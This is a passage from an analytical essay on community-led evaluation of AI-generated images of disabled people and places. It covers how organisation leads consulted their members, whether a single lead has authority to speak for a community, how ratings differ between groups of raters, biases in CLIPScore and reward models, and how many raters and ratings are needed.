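The choice of account therefore affects even routine quality control, such as dropping raters who disagree with the majority. This makes sense if raters are identifying objects, but not if the developer wants to know how opinion in a community divides. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) criticise annotation practice for reducing quality to performance thresholds and overlooking the contextual knowledge that socially sensitive judgements need.

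Some of the accounts can be combined. A jury's verdict has force partly because jurors are likely to get the facts right (evidence) and partly because the court picked them at random (authority). Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible, because designers can't claim to defer to people they selected for agreeing with them.

### How the leads consulted their communities

Microsoft recruited the three disability organisations through its own connections and an international NGO, and paid them under contract. At each organisation one person volunteered as lead and worked on the project three days a week for three months. The lead for blindness in Kenya had spent three years there and supported programmes that design and test assistive technology. The lead for short stature had helped found her organisation 12 years earlier, and the American lead had been an administrative manager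 for 18 months. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the same organisations govern their data, reports that two of the three leads belong to the disability community they represent.

Each lead drafted a set of themes by arranging photographs as a magazine, with a cover and feature pages, then took the draft to other people. Thieme and colleagues recorded whom they consulted, who was absent and how much the themes changed.

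| | Blindness, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Over 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges | Over 600 members | Over 7,500 members |
| People consulted | 16 in a workshop, then more than 50 on field trips | 57 | 23 |
| Who they were | In the workshop, younger adults from Nairobi with formal jobs | Adults aged 21 to 61, mostly women, from several regions | Board members and committee chairs |
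| Who was absent | From the workshop, rural members, younger children and students | Elderly members | The LGBTQ sub-community, the inclusion director and the young adults coordinator |
| Change to the themes | High | Medium | Low |

Some of the counts are approximate. The 57 people of short stature include 37 whom the lead interviewed online and two groups of nine, which add up to only 55. The American lead met five board members in person and then 18 board members and committee chairs online, so the total is 23 only if nobody attended both meetings.

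The organisation's mission is mainly to serve children and young adults in education, but the 16 participants in the blindness workshop were working adults. The lead partly made up for this afterwards. According to *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, field trips to urban and rural schools and colleges brought in more than 50 people, who helped to produce and review photographs.

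The American consultation reached 23 of about 7,500 members, all of them office-holders. It changed the themes little, which could mean that the lead already knew what members wanted, or that the board and the committee chairs largely shared her views. The consultation was weak as a survey of members' opinions. But if the members elected the board, its approval may carry more authority than that of 23 members whom the lead happened to meet.

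In all three organisations, the consultation covered themes and real photographs, and the lead then rated the generated pictures without the members. Members may have agreed that pictures should show blind students using braille devices in inclusive classrooms, but the lead decided whether to deduct one point or two for a badly drawn device.

### The dispute over rural pictures

At the Nairobi workshop, some participants objected to showing blind people in rural settings because they feared this would reinforce stereotypes. They also recognised the risk that a group of city dwellers would be deciding how rural people may appear.

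The lead thought that pictures rural members liked might harm the community's long-term goals, but that imposing the urban view would limit how rural members could express their identity. The lead told the researchers that "a broad compromise is much better" than declaring one side right, and proposed to consult rural members and hold another workshop if the tension persisted.

The lead then visited rural areas and met many visually impaired farmers. Farming had not been among the planned themes because, the lead explained, "we assumed visually impaired people didn't farm". The library gained a farming section of 13 photographs. The lead saw it as a way to show the range of work that blind people do, which partly addressed the worry about stereotypes.

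Part of this dispute was about facts. The original plan rested on a false belief, which was corrected by visiting farms and could not have been corrected by a vote in Nairobi, however fair the procedure. But learning that blind people farm doesn't settle how prominent farming should be in pictures meant for outsiders, and rural members had at least as good a claim to decide that as the workshop participants did. The episode also shows that a lead with an organisation's trust and several years' experience can still be wrong about its members.

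The ratings don't show any of this reasoning. The published record for an image of a visually impaired person scattering grain shows a score of 2, which could reflect a clumsy drawing or some remaining unease about rural scenes. Nothing suggests that the lead marked rural pictures down, but a scorer trained on these ratings would learn such a tendency if it existed.

### Whether one lead can have authority

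*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* cites Coyne's authority account to justify using a single lead for each community. The researchers summarise it as the case in which a person has received authority to speak for a group. Coyne's own position is harder on them, because it calls it "implausible that a lone annotator has any authority" merely through being an annotator. The argument runs roughly as follows:

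1. Apart from any evidence it provides, a rating binds designers who disagree with it only if the rater has authority.
2. Authority needs a source, such as consent, fairness or democratic representation. Doing an annotator's job is not a source.
3. Annotators can acquire authority if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers agree to be bound by them. This is easier to accept for a group than for one person.
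4. A single volunteer is neither a random selection nor a representative group.
5. A lead therefore has no authority over the designers.

The natural reply to premise 3 is that random or representative selection is not the only way someone can come to speak for a community. Coyne writes that annotators "must" be selected this way, but the argument concerns ordinary annotators, who have no other claim. Nobody voted for them, and only the designers consented to their role. A lead may have another claim, based on consent or democratic representation, both of which Coyne lists as possible sources. For example, a trade union's negotiator is one person and isn't chosen by lot, but she can speak for the members because the union sent her.

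This reply works in principle. It means the Community Scorer researchers can't rely on Coyne for their conclusion and have to show that each lead had a mandate. Their grounds are that the organisation chose the lead as its representative and that the lead spent months building consensus.

On the first ground, the American lead has the clearest case. Members pay to join and can vote in elections, and the board decides by majority whether to take part in major outside projects. Presumably it approved this one. But the lead told Choksi and colleagues that members from long-established families "pull extra weight", and that seats on the committee for the national conference depend on "who knows who". She also worried that any public statement could seem to speak for the entire membership, and rating 300 pictures on the members' behalf more or less does speak for all of them.

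The Kenyan blindness organisation fits the union comparison less well. It serves learners, many of them children, and the published accounts don't describe them electing anyone. The lead's standing comes from the organisation's work and the consultation. The Kenyan organisation for people of short stature has members and a constitution, and its lead often uses large WhatsApp groups to ask members for consent to share data. Choksi and colleagues present this as a sign of trust, although a member with doubts might find it hard to refuse in front of everyone.

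The second ground, deliberation, reverses the order. The blindness lead heard a real dispute, looked for people who had been missing and changed the library as a result. The American lead, who has the strongest formal mandate, consulted only officers and changed little. Deliberation can give participants a reason to accept a compromise they dislike, but it is less clear why someone who never heard of the workshop should accept it.

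Coyne's other condition, that designers agree to be bound, deserves more attention. The researchers treated the lead's ratings as final when they trained the scorers. No company has publicly promised that its image generator will follow those ratings, so a lead's full authority over a dataset may not extend to the pictures that most people see.

### If the ratings are evidence

The lead may not need authority to speak for the community. Coyne allows that one person could be unusually good at detecting what a community believes, and recommends the evidence account for questions such as whether a tone is culturally appropriate. Many of the judgements about a portrayal seem to be of this kind. On the evidence account, a single lead is acceptable if the ratings match what members think.

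A few other members could test that by rating the same pictures, but the researchers relied on the lead alone, out of respect for the community's choice of representative. Relying on the lead is reasonable if the lead has the authority to speak for the community, but it leaves out the most important check if the ratings are meant to be evidence.

The researchers' own explanations sometimes fit the evidence account better than the one they cite. When the blindness lead re-rated some pictures after six months, the lead lowered several scores because of things missed the first time, such as a white cane used in the wrong situation. The researchers describe this as a refinement of judgement, which implies that a rating can be right or wrong regardless of what the lead decides.

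But on some questions, a community has no settled view for a detector to find. The American lead discussed "separation staring", her term for the way people of average height stare at someone with dwarfism. She was open to pictures of a world where this doesn't happen, but said she would still feel validated if some pictures showed it, because they would be true to life. Others in her organisation could reasonably disagree. There may be no community view to report until they have argued it out, and any view they then reach will partly be something they decided.

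Coyne proposes separating such questions and giving each its own raters and rules. A blind person who uses a cane every day could judge how someone holds it, a survey could find out whether a scene feels respectful, and a representative panel could decide how much staring or rural life to show. No one person would then have to both judge accuracy and decide for the whole community. But the proposal conflicts with what the leads found when they tried to score aspects of a picture separately, and it would be a lot of work for a small charity. A compromise that would take less work is to settle the contested themes collectively in advance and let the lead rate individual pictures. The Community Library comes close to this, although in the American case it was mostly the board that settled the themes.

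### Organisations as proxies

Thieme and colleagues chose advocacy organisations as proxies because such organisations have a defined membership and existing ways of settling disputes. The researchers also wanted to avoid assuming that everyone with the same disability shares an identity. Differences between the two dwarfism organisations support that caution. The Kenyan lead preferred the term "people of short stature" and wanted to show leadership at work and the clothing and languages of 42 tribes. The American lead preferred "people with dwarfism", emphasised family and celebration, and had to decide how to cover about 400 types of dwarfism.

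An organisation can also reach people researchers would miss. The leads spoke the local languages and knew which groups they had left out, which is how the farmers came to be included in the library.

An organisation's membership can differ from the group of people who have the disability, though. The American organisation includes many relatives of average height, and the Kenyan blindness lead counted sighted teachers and a technician who repairs braille machines as part of the community. Meanwhile, a blind Kenyan who left school decades ago may have no connection with an organisation for learners. A label such as "the Kenyan blindness scorer" therefore overstates whom the organisation represents. Microsoft also decided which organisations to approach, so the jury-learning problem recurs in that choice. Members can argue with their organisation's lead, but blind people outside the organisation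 can't make Microsoft consult a different organisation.

The link to the community can be much weaker, as in a later image library. *Dear AI, here's how to portray amputees correctly* (Zerfass, 2026), a Microsoft feature, describes two collections of about 400 images each, one for people with upper-limb amputations and one for people with lower-limb amputations. More than 60 people contributed. Microsoft and Ottobock, a manufacturer of prosthetic limbs, backed the project. An Ottobock executive says that the people affected, not the two companies, decide how AI represents amputees.

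The contributors may well have been free to submit what they wanted. Andreas Onea, the Austrian television presenter who moderates the upper-limb group, lost an arm as a child and knows what current generators get wrong. But he is not described as accountable to a membership, and a company that sells prostheses has an interest in how often amputees appear wearing them. The accompanying campaign shows people climbing Mount Everest and walking the red carpet. Thieme and colleagues list disabled people as superheroes among the stereotypes that communities have long endured. Contributions like these can be good evidence of what some amputees want, but there is little reason to think the contributors have the authority to speak for amputees as a community.

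### Who set the task

In *When Is Data Annotation Participatory?*, Diebold and Tan (2026) address how much a rater must control before rating counts as participation. According to *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, they hold that annotation is participatory when it gives people authority over how to frame the problem, for example by letting them define the categories. Scoring pictures on several dimensions would not qualify if researchers had chosen the dimensions.

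By this standard, making the libraries was largely participatory. The leads chose the themes, photographs and words for their communities, although the researchers acknowledge that the software steered them by asking for about five themes of equal size. LIVS also does well, because residents helped create the six criteria that annotators used to compare pictures of Montréal.

The rating task is a mixed case. Leads decided for themselves what made a portrayal good, and their difficulties with early versions changed the design. But the researchers chose the generators, the scale and the cutoff for filtering, and they wrote the test prompts. The 40 prompts for blindness include a cowboy, a piano tuner and a visitor to "a fancy law firm", but no farmer, and none of them mentions Kenya.

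The researchers also decided which pictures were too offensive for the leads to see, and one of their grounds was total erasure of the disability. Erasure is fairly easy to identify for dwarfism, but many people with low vision look like anybody else when they aren't using a cane or another device. A picture with no visible sign of low vision could be an erasure or an accurate portrait, and it seems the community should decide which. The reason for the screening was humane, but here the researchers' judgement replaced the leads'.

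Jungs de Almeida, D'Ignazio and Suresh (2026) held shared workshops where journalists and activists annotated news stories about gender-related violence, in several languages and over repeated rounds. The disability leads, by contrast, discussed portrayals with others but then rated alone, so no one else could object to a particular score.

These details affect who is responsible when something goes wrong. Coyne warns of "agency laundering", in which designers advertise that they have deferred to others while keeping most of the control, so that blame appears to shift to those others along with the credit. The Community Scorer researchers are open about the choices they made, so the charge is hard to bring against them. A company that advertised a filter as approved by the blind community would be more open to it, especially if the company had chosen the cutoff itself.

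### Control after the ratings are in

Microsoft states that the organisation behind a library owns it, decides whether and how to share it, and can later remove a person's data on request. This is much more control than people usually have over photographs in AI training data. However, the three organisations had already agreed, in contracts signed before the library existed, to release the finished dataset openly, though they could still set conditions on sharing.

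Removing a photograph also has limited effect. Anyone who has downloaded the library may keep a copy. The photograph's description may already have been used to generate three pictures, which the lead rated and which were then used to train a scorer.

The organisations appear to have less control over the ratings than over the photographs. The ethics statement of *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* says that each organisation governs access to its own library, but describes no such control over the ratings or the scorers. The researchers release the ratings so that others can build new evaluators. If the Kenyan organisation changed its mind about rural pictures, it could add photographs to its library, but existing scorers would still apply the old standard. For a community that wants authority, the power to withdraw or replace a scorer may matter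 more than owning the photographs.

Choksi and colleagues helped the leads write licences for the libraries. After interviews and a 90-minute class on copyright, each lead spent an hour working through a worksheet with a researcher. The leads first chose between two standard Creative Commons licences. CC0 lets anyone do anything with the material. CC BY-SA also lets people adapt it and use it commercially, but they must give credit and share the result on the same terms. The leads then added their own permissions, restrictions and statements of values.

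All three chose CC BY-SA, because they associated it with ownership and control. Their additions reflect quite different histories:

- The Kenyan blindness lead allowed AI training and copying but not remixing or modification. People had taken pictures of disabled people out of context and turned them into memes, and many of the organisation's members are children.
- The lead for short stature in Kenya allowed a wide range of uses and considered allowing commercial ones. She prohibited surveillance, discriminatory profiling and attempts to identify the people shown.
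- The American lead excluded the media, for-profit organisations, and any pharmaceutical or entertainment use. Her organisation has long refused requests to help market treatments for dwarfism, and its licence says that members "do not wish to be altered or changed".

Some of these additions contradict the underlying licence. CC BY-SA permits remixing, which the blindness lead forbade, and commercial use, which the American lead largely ruled out. It is also unclear whether a picture from a generator trained on the blindness library would count as a modification. The worksheet helped the leads express what they wanted, but a lawyer would need to turn their answers into consistent terms.

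The American restriction could also defeat part of the library's purpose. Companies make most of the widely used image generators, including the three in the scorer experiments. If the ban on for-profit organisations is read literally, it keeps the photographs from the developers whose portrayals the community most wants to change. The organisation could grant exceptions, and it would gain some bargaining power because companies would have to ask for them.

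The leads doubted that anyone would enforce the terms. The blindness lead asked whether they were "just suggestions", and whether the organisation or Hugging Face, the website that hosts the libraries, would have to watch for misuse. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that a licence does not provide monitoring or money for a legal dispute, possibly with a company in another country. Careless developers can therefore use a library with little risk of being caught, though unclear terms may lead careful developers to avoid it.

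## How ratings differ between groups of raters

The case for community ratings depends partly on whether people in different groups score the same pictures differently, and by how much. If the Kenyan lead and a contractor in another country would both have given the picture of the shopkeeper a 2, it would matter little in practice which of them rated it.

### Group difference, taste and noise

Two people can disagree about a picture for reasons unrelated to the groups they belong to. In this invented example, three Ghanaians and three Germans score a picture of a Ghanaian man waving with his left hand, which some Ghanaians consider rude. They also score a watercolour of a market twice, a week apart.

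| Rater | Left-handed wave | Market | Market, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ama, Ghana | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Kofi, Ghana | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Esi, Ghana | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Anna, Germany | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Jonas, Germany | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Lena, Germany | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The Ghanaians give the picture of the wave an average of 1.3, and the Germans give it 4.3. This gap is a systematic group difference if it would reappear with new raters from the two countries. Both groups give the picture of the market an average of 4 the first time they rate it, but Kofi and Jonas dislike it both times, which reflects individual taste. Lena's ratings of 5 and 1 for the same picture are noise, whether she clicked carelessly or her mood changed.

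A simple model splits the rating that person $i$ from group $G$ gives picture $p$ into the same parts:

$$x_{ip} = m_p + g_{Gp} + t_{ip} + e_{ip}$$

Here $m_p$ is the picture's average rating over everyone, $g_{Gp}$ is how far the group's average differs from that average, $t_{ip}$ is how far the person's settled opinion differs from the group's, and $e_{ip}$ is noise. To estimate $g$, researchers need several people from each group to rate the same picture. To separate $t$ from $e$, they need the same person to rate it twice, and few studies do both.

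### Judgements of harm

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring $g$ properly. Its dataset, DIVE, has ratings from 637 people in the US and the UK, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age band and ethnicity. Each person judged about 50 of 1,000 generated pictures, so each picture has about 32 ratings. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely), raters scored how harmful they found each picture and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

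| Raters | Average harm to me | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

The researchers then compared groups while controlling for the picture's topic and the raters' other characteristics. A woman's score for harm to herself was higher than a man's for harm to himself with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57. For the youngest and oldest raters, the probability was 0.503, a statistically significant but negligible difference. If scores followed a normal distribution, 0.57 would correspond to about a quarter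 of a standard deviation.

When raters were asked about harm to others, the gender gap shrank to 0.52 and the gap between Black and White raters to 0.53. White raters' average guess about others, 1.15, is close to the 1.20 that Black raters reported for themselves. The two groups may have had different pictures in mind, but some of the difference seems to come from what bothers people personally, not from what they can imagine bothering someone else. The wording of the question therefore affects how much the choice of rater matters.

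Raters in the same group generally agreed with each other only slightly more than with outsiders. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, women's agreement was 0.25 with other women and 0.24 with men. Some narrower groups were more cohesive. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other at 0.33 and with everyone else at 0.24. But East Asian raters aged 44 and over agreed less with each other (0.19) than with outsiders (0.23). Of the 41 groups tested, only three showed a statistically significant difference between in-group and outside agreement after correction for multiple testing: Black raters as a whole and the two younger age bands of Black raters.

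A small average gap between groups can hide large gaps on particular pictures. To look for these, the researchers drew five ratings per picture from one group and five from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 450 pictures in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that other raters passed, or roughly one in seventeen. This suggests that a pool without those raters would miss some problems. The evidence is weaker than 100 repetitions might suggest, because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per picture. Repeatedly drawing five of the same six can't show that new raters would flag the same pictures.

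DIVE also probably exaggerates how much people disagree about ordinary images. Its pictures came from a challenge to make image generators produce something unsafe, and the researchers favoured the ones that trained safety reviewers had disagreed about.

In this kind of task, careless raters are hard to tell apart from lenient ones. The researchers mixed in five harmless pictures, such as a photo of an Irish dog, to catch people who weren't paying attention, but someone who clicks "not at all harmful" every time passes all five. So they also flagged anyone who chose that answer more than 35 times, then read the person's comments and checked their timing before deciding whether to drop them. The manual check matters because an automatic rule can't distinguish a careless rater from a sincere one who finds most pictures harmless. If such sincere raters are more common in one group, the rule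 removes part of the group difference along with the careless ratings.

### Inside and outside the place depicted

For community ratings, a more relevant comparison is between people who belong to the place or group in the picture and people who don't. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of this kind, using over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The annotators looked at real photographs and generated pictures of six everyday things, including cars, cooking pots and storefronts. Among other tasks, they said which regions the object and its background could come from.

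People from a region were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs of it as representative. Results for generated images were mixed overall, but outsiders often accepted rural scenes and rudimentary buildings as representative of Africa or Southeast Asia when people living there did not. Outsiders were also more willing to accept plates of meat and potatoes as representative of Europe. One annotator in Southeast Asia looked for places that were "classy or elegant" when judging whether a background was European. Another said they checked Google's image search, which may well return the same kind of stereotyped pictures that the generators were trained on.

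The generators in that study are long out of date. The study also had only one person from each region judge each picture, so a regional difference on any single picture can't be distinguished from a personal one. The pattern across thousands of pictures is more convincing, but it rests on 15 to 25 annotators per region, which is a small sample for a group as broad as "Africa".

*CulturalFrames*, by contrast, used only raters from the country depicted, three for each picture. All had been born there and had spent most of their childhood there, yet their agreement on overall scores was only 0.36 on a scale similar to DIVE's. In Japan and Iran, most of the raters' complaints were about things the prompt did not mention, such as a missing ritual or the wrong clothes. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds were about something the prompt had stated explicitly. Raters in different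 countries may have different expectations, or the generators may fail in different ways on Japanese and Canadian scenes. Having each country's raters judge the other's pictures would separate these explanations.

*Going PLACES* offers the richest examples of what local raters notice, though no measurement of how often outsiders miss it. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. After workshops on AI safety, students wrote prompts, looked at 12 pictures for each, and submitted the harmful ones with an explanation. The result was 26,139 prompt–image pairs. Some of the objections would be obvious to almost anyone, as when a prompt for a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people produced a White man operating on a sheep. Others depend on local knowledge:

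- In Karnataka, a prompt for children greeting their elders respectfully produced a child shaking hands, when the student expected the child to touch the elder's feet.
- In Ghana, students objected to a man waving with his left hand, and to Ga fishermen at work on a Tuesday, which is taboo.
- In Nigeria, some participants flagged a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft.

An outsider might give any of these pictures a 5 without being careless or insensitive. The students didn't all judge the same pictures, and the researchers had encouraged them to draw on local metaphors and symbols, so the dataset shows that such objections exist but not how common they are among Ghanaians. Every participant was a university student, and a 40-year-old fisherman might object to different things.

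The researchers compared their data with data from an earlier online challenge that used the same interface and had mostly North American participants. Only 83 prompts appeared in both. A single prolific participant produced a large part of the earlier data that looked different, so that part of the difference reflected that person's habits rather than geography.

### What disabled people object to

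Much of the later work builds on a 2024 study in which Mack, Qadri and colleagues held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. Their paper, *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, reports that image generators repeatedly produced a few reductive types. Thieme and colleagues summarise these as people who look sad, lonely, inactive or incapable, often with the equipment more prominent than its user, which participants found dehumanising. The participants disagreed on some points, and one of their suggestions was to show several different pictures for each prompt.

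In most such studies, researchers had chosen the task. Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025), in *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility*, instead asked 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or access needs to write and edit their own prompts. This revealed problems where disability intersects with race and class. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* that the pictures tended to default to white people. Participants mostly couldn't get the pictures they wanted by rewording their prompts.

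Neither study had nondisabled people rate the same pictures. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how a general pool would have responded. In that study, 103 people in the US, 65 of them nondisabled and 35 disabled, imagined choosing pictures for a presentation about disability. Each saw eight pictures with a known stereotype and two without. The stereotypes included pity, superhero imagery, hospital scenes and wrongly drawn equipment.

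On a scale of 1 to 7 for how well the picture represented the person, the stereotyped pictures averaged 3.86 and the others 4.62. Participants still didn't reject the stereotyped pictures. Their average likelihood of using one was 4.08, near the middle of the scale. Their comments help explain why. Many wanted the person to "look" disabled, and some accepted a stereotype to make the disability obvious. That is a reasonable aim for someone choosing a picture for a flyer, but a disabled person may reasonably object to a picture that shows the wheelchair more than the person. The two will disagree even if both look at the picture carefully.

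### What general scoring models favour

The prompt-matching metric CLIPScore has a similar bias towards visible disability. In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) made 119,680 pictures with 17 generators, from prompts such as "Photo of a disabled Person reading a book". They cropped each picture to its main person, sorted the results into ten clusters by appearance, and scored how well each matched a text naming the disability. The two clusters full of wheelchairs scored highest, at 0.24 and 0.22, and were also the least varied. One with many blindfolds scored 0.20, while clusters of people studying, cooking or exercising scored between 0.16 and 0.18.

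Part of that gap is justified. The low-scoring clusters include pictures from prompts that mentioned no disability, and a wheelchair is good evidence that a picture matches "disabled person". But a deaf student reading in a library may look like any other student. A developer who generated 64 such pictures and kept the one with the highest CLIPScore would tend to discard that portrayal for one with an obvious sign of disability.

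Hall and colleagues found much the same with places. A CLIPScore that compares a picture with the name of a region was 2 to 5 points higher for generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were often strongly stereotyped, than for real photographs or generated pictures of Europe. Thieme and colleagues add that common metrics often penalise authentic assistive technology and reward mistakes, such as a braille display drawn as a sheet of paper. These findings may help explain why general metrics agreed so little with the community leads.

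CLIPScore wasn't trained on people's preferences, so these results may not apply to reward models. Human Preference Score v2 started as the same kind of model and was then fine-tuned on preferences, which could have strengthened the bias, weakened it or left it unchanged. In *CulturalFrames* it predicted overall ratings poorly, and the researchers suspect that its preference data came from too narrow a range of annotators and prompts. The garish colours that came from tuning a generator on this model are more direct evidence of a bias in style.

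None of these tests isolates skin tone or gender. To do that, a researcher could take a picture of a doctor, change only her skin tone, and see whether the reward changes. Repeating this over a few hundred pictures would show whether the reward model consistently scores one skin tone higher. Comparing average scores for pictures of light-skinned and dark-skinned people wouldn't be enough, because generators may draw some people worse than others, and a reward model that gave those pictures lower scores for poor drawing would look biased.

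Replacing the general model with general human ratings might not remove such biases. *CulturalFrames* raters could flag an image as stereotyped, but these flags correlated only weakly with their overall scores (−0.21), while ratings of how well the image matched the prompt correlated more strongly (0.68). A reward model trained on the overall scores would learn mainly to reward images that match the prompt, even though every rater came from the country depicted.

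Automatic and human judges can even rank two image generators in opposite orders. Tian and colleagues compared how negatively Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3 portray mental disorders. Automatic sentiment analysis rated Stable Diffusion XL as more negative, but human evaluators chose DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3 drew more detailed scenes, which may have conveyed a gloomy mood that the software didn't detect.

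### Does each group need its own raters?

Differences between group averages of the size DIVE found don't imply that each group needs its own raters. Suppose two groups' ratings have the same normal spread and their averages lie a quarter of a standard deviation apart. If a developer picks one person at random from each group, the person from the second group will be closer to the first group's average 49% of the time. Group membership becomes informative only when the developer averages over many people.

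In Ghana, waving with the left hand is considered rude. One Ghanaian rater who knows this is more useful for judging an image of a left-handed wave than a thousand German raters who don't, because the Germans all miss the same problem, and averaging their ratings can't correct it. A developer would learn more by asking which images a group sees differently, and why, than by measuring how far apart the groups are overall.

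When groups rate images differently because one knows something the other doesn't, outsiders can sometimes learn it. Mack, Jiang and colleagues gave some participants a one-page lesson on disability stereotypes. Those participants became less willing to use stereotyped pictures, by about 0.6 points out of 7, a significantly larger drop than among people who didn't see the lesson. Automatic warnings about individual pictures had no significant effect. But the lesson's effect was modest, and some people recognised the stereotype and still wanted the picture, so teaching raters what a community objects to doesn't make them care about it as much as the community does.

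The same experiment shows the risk of inferring raters' views from a group label. Two participants who identified as disabled rated their likelihood of using a picture of a person in a blindfold as 7, meaning very likely. After learning about the stereotype, both changed their answer to 1. Only one of the 103 participants was blind or visually impaired, so at least one of these two had a different disability. A developer who had recruited them as "disabled raters" to check pictures of blind people would have recorded two high ratings for a stereotyped picture.

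Other labels are just as coarse. DIVE merged the recruitment platform's categories, so its "East Asian" raters include people from the Middle East and its "South Asian" raters include Southeast Asians. In *Going PLACES*, a student in Karnataka complained that a prompt for an Indian bride produced only North Indian weddings. A pool of "Indian raters" recruited in Delhi might never raise that objection. In LIVS, no single demographic factor explained the differences in preferences among Montréal residents. Johnson and colleagues avoided part of the problem by treating their workshop participants as experts in their own experience rather than as representatives of everyone who shares their identity.

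Adding more categories soon leaves too few raters in each group. DIVE's 30 groups have about 21 raters each. Recording whether each person is disabled would double the number of groups, and also dividing them among ten regions would bring it to 600, with about one person per group. It would then be impossible to tell $g$ from $t$. People in these narrower groups would not necessarily be more alike in outlook either, as the older East Asian raters show.

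Some developers may hope to avoid recruiting raters by telling a language model to answer as a member of the group. The DIVE paper tested this with Gemma, a small multimodal model. When the prompt specified a gender, age band and ethnicity, Gemma's scores had a tau of about 0.23 with the ratings of people who fit that description, compared with 0.02 when it specified none. The demographic details may not have caused the improvement, because only the prompt that included them explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. Without that explanation, Gemma had to guess which end of the scale was which, and that alone could explain the difference. A fairer test would explain the scale in both prompts, then check whether a model told to answer as a young Black woman matches the ratings of young Black women better than those of older White men.

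Recruiting members of a group doesn't settle how to use their ratings, even when the group shares a view. Participants in *Going PLACES* flagged an image of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. Christians and Muslims there might well disagree about whether the image is offensive or a welcome sign of friendship, and some in each group would agree with the other. A model trained only on the flags would learn to avoid generating the scene for all of them.

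## How many raters and ratings are enough

The number of raters needed, and the number of pictures each should rate, depends on what the ratings are for. Training a scorer to predict one lead's ratings takes a few hundred ratings from that lead. To find out how consistent the lead is, she has to rate some pictures twice. Describing what a whole community thinks takes more people, and extra ratings from the lead can't replace them.

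### Learning one person's standard

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* compares versions of each scorer trained on different numbers of ratings, using five random starting points, and checks each version against the lead's ratings of the held-out pictures. Even a small number of ratings gave a large improvement over untrained Phi-4. Agreement kept rising with more ratings and, according to the paper, levelled off at around 300. One community supplied fewer than 300 ratings, and its scorer was unreliable.

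The figure of 300 is less certain than it looks, because the researchers had asked each lead for 300 ratings before they drew the curve. The curve therefore ends close to the point where it supposedly levels off. They would need a run with 500 or 600 ratings to show that the extra ones add nothing. The unreliable scorer is also only one case, and its community differed from the others in other ways besides the number of ratings.

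A curve can flatten for other reasons too. Phi-4 is a small model and may have reached its capacity before it learned everything in the ratings. The 300 pictures also come from only 100 descriptions, so a lead who rates three versions of the shopkeeper teaches the scorer about only one scene. Ratings of 300 different scenes might have improved the scorer further.

An organisation can look for its own stopping point by training on 100, 200 and 300 ratings and comparing the results on held-out pictures.

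### Rating the same picture twice

When the lead for blindness in Kenya re-rated some pictures after six months, the two sets of ratings had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54. Most changes were by a single point.

The paper acknowledges some "inherent stochasticity" in the ratings but attributes the changes to refined judgement rather than random noise, because the lead lowered several scores after noticing faults missed in the first round, such as a blindfold. The second round was also shorter, which may have left more attention for each picture.

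Noise would produce much the same pattern. Some pictures get a high score the first time partly by luck, and those tend to score lower the second time even if the rater has learned nothing. Anyone who then looks for a reason will usually find a fault, because generated pictures have many. A lead who had become more critical should also have given lower scores overall, but the paper describes the two rounds' distributions as broadly aligned. Overlooking a blindfold is a lapse of attention, which is a form of noise.

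Each explanation is probably true of some pictures. A third round would help separate them. If the lead's judgement sharpened, the second and third rounds should agree more closely than the first and second did.

What to do next depends on why the ratings changed. If leads get better at rating with practice, they should rate a batch of practice pictures first, and the researchers should discard that batch. If the changes are noise, the lead can rate each picture twice and take the average. Under the usual assumptions, this would raise the reliability of the ratings from 0.54 to about 0.70, but the lead would rate half as many pictures for the same work. The reason for the changes makes little difference for the existing scorer, because it learned from first-round ratings, some of which the lead would now change.

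The paper uses 0.54 as an estimate of the highest agreement a scorer could reach, but the real limit is probably higher. That figure comes from comparing the lead's first and second ratings, which both contain noise. A scorer that had learned the lead's settled judgement perfectly would add no noise of its own, so its agreement could reach roughly the square root of 0.54, or 0.73. The blindness scorer reached 0.24, so the lead's inconsistency explains only a small part of its weakness. Nobody has published a repeat test for the other two leads.

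### From one person to a community

Suppose the Kenyan organisation wants to know what average score its members would give to a generator's pictures of blind people at work. It picks $R$ members at random, and each rates $n$ pictures, drawn at random for that member. The variance of the resulting average is

$$\frac{s_b^2}{R} + \frac{s_e^2}{Rn}$$

Here $s_b$ is the spread between raters, or how much members' averages differ because some are stricter than others, and $s_e$ is the spread within one rater, or how much a member's ratings vary around her own average. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's average and the community's.

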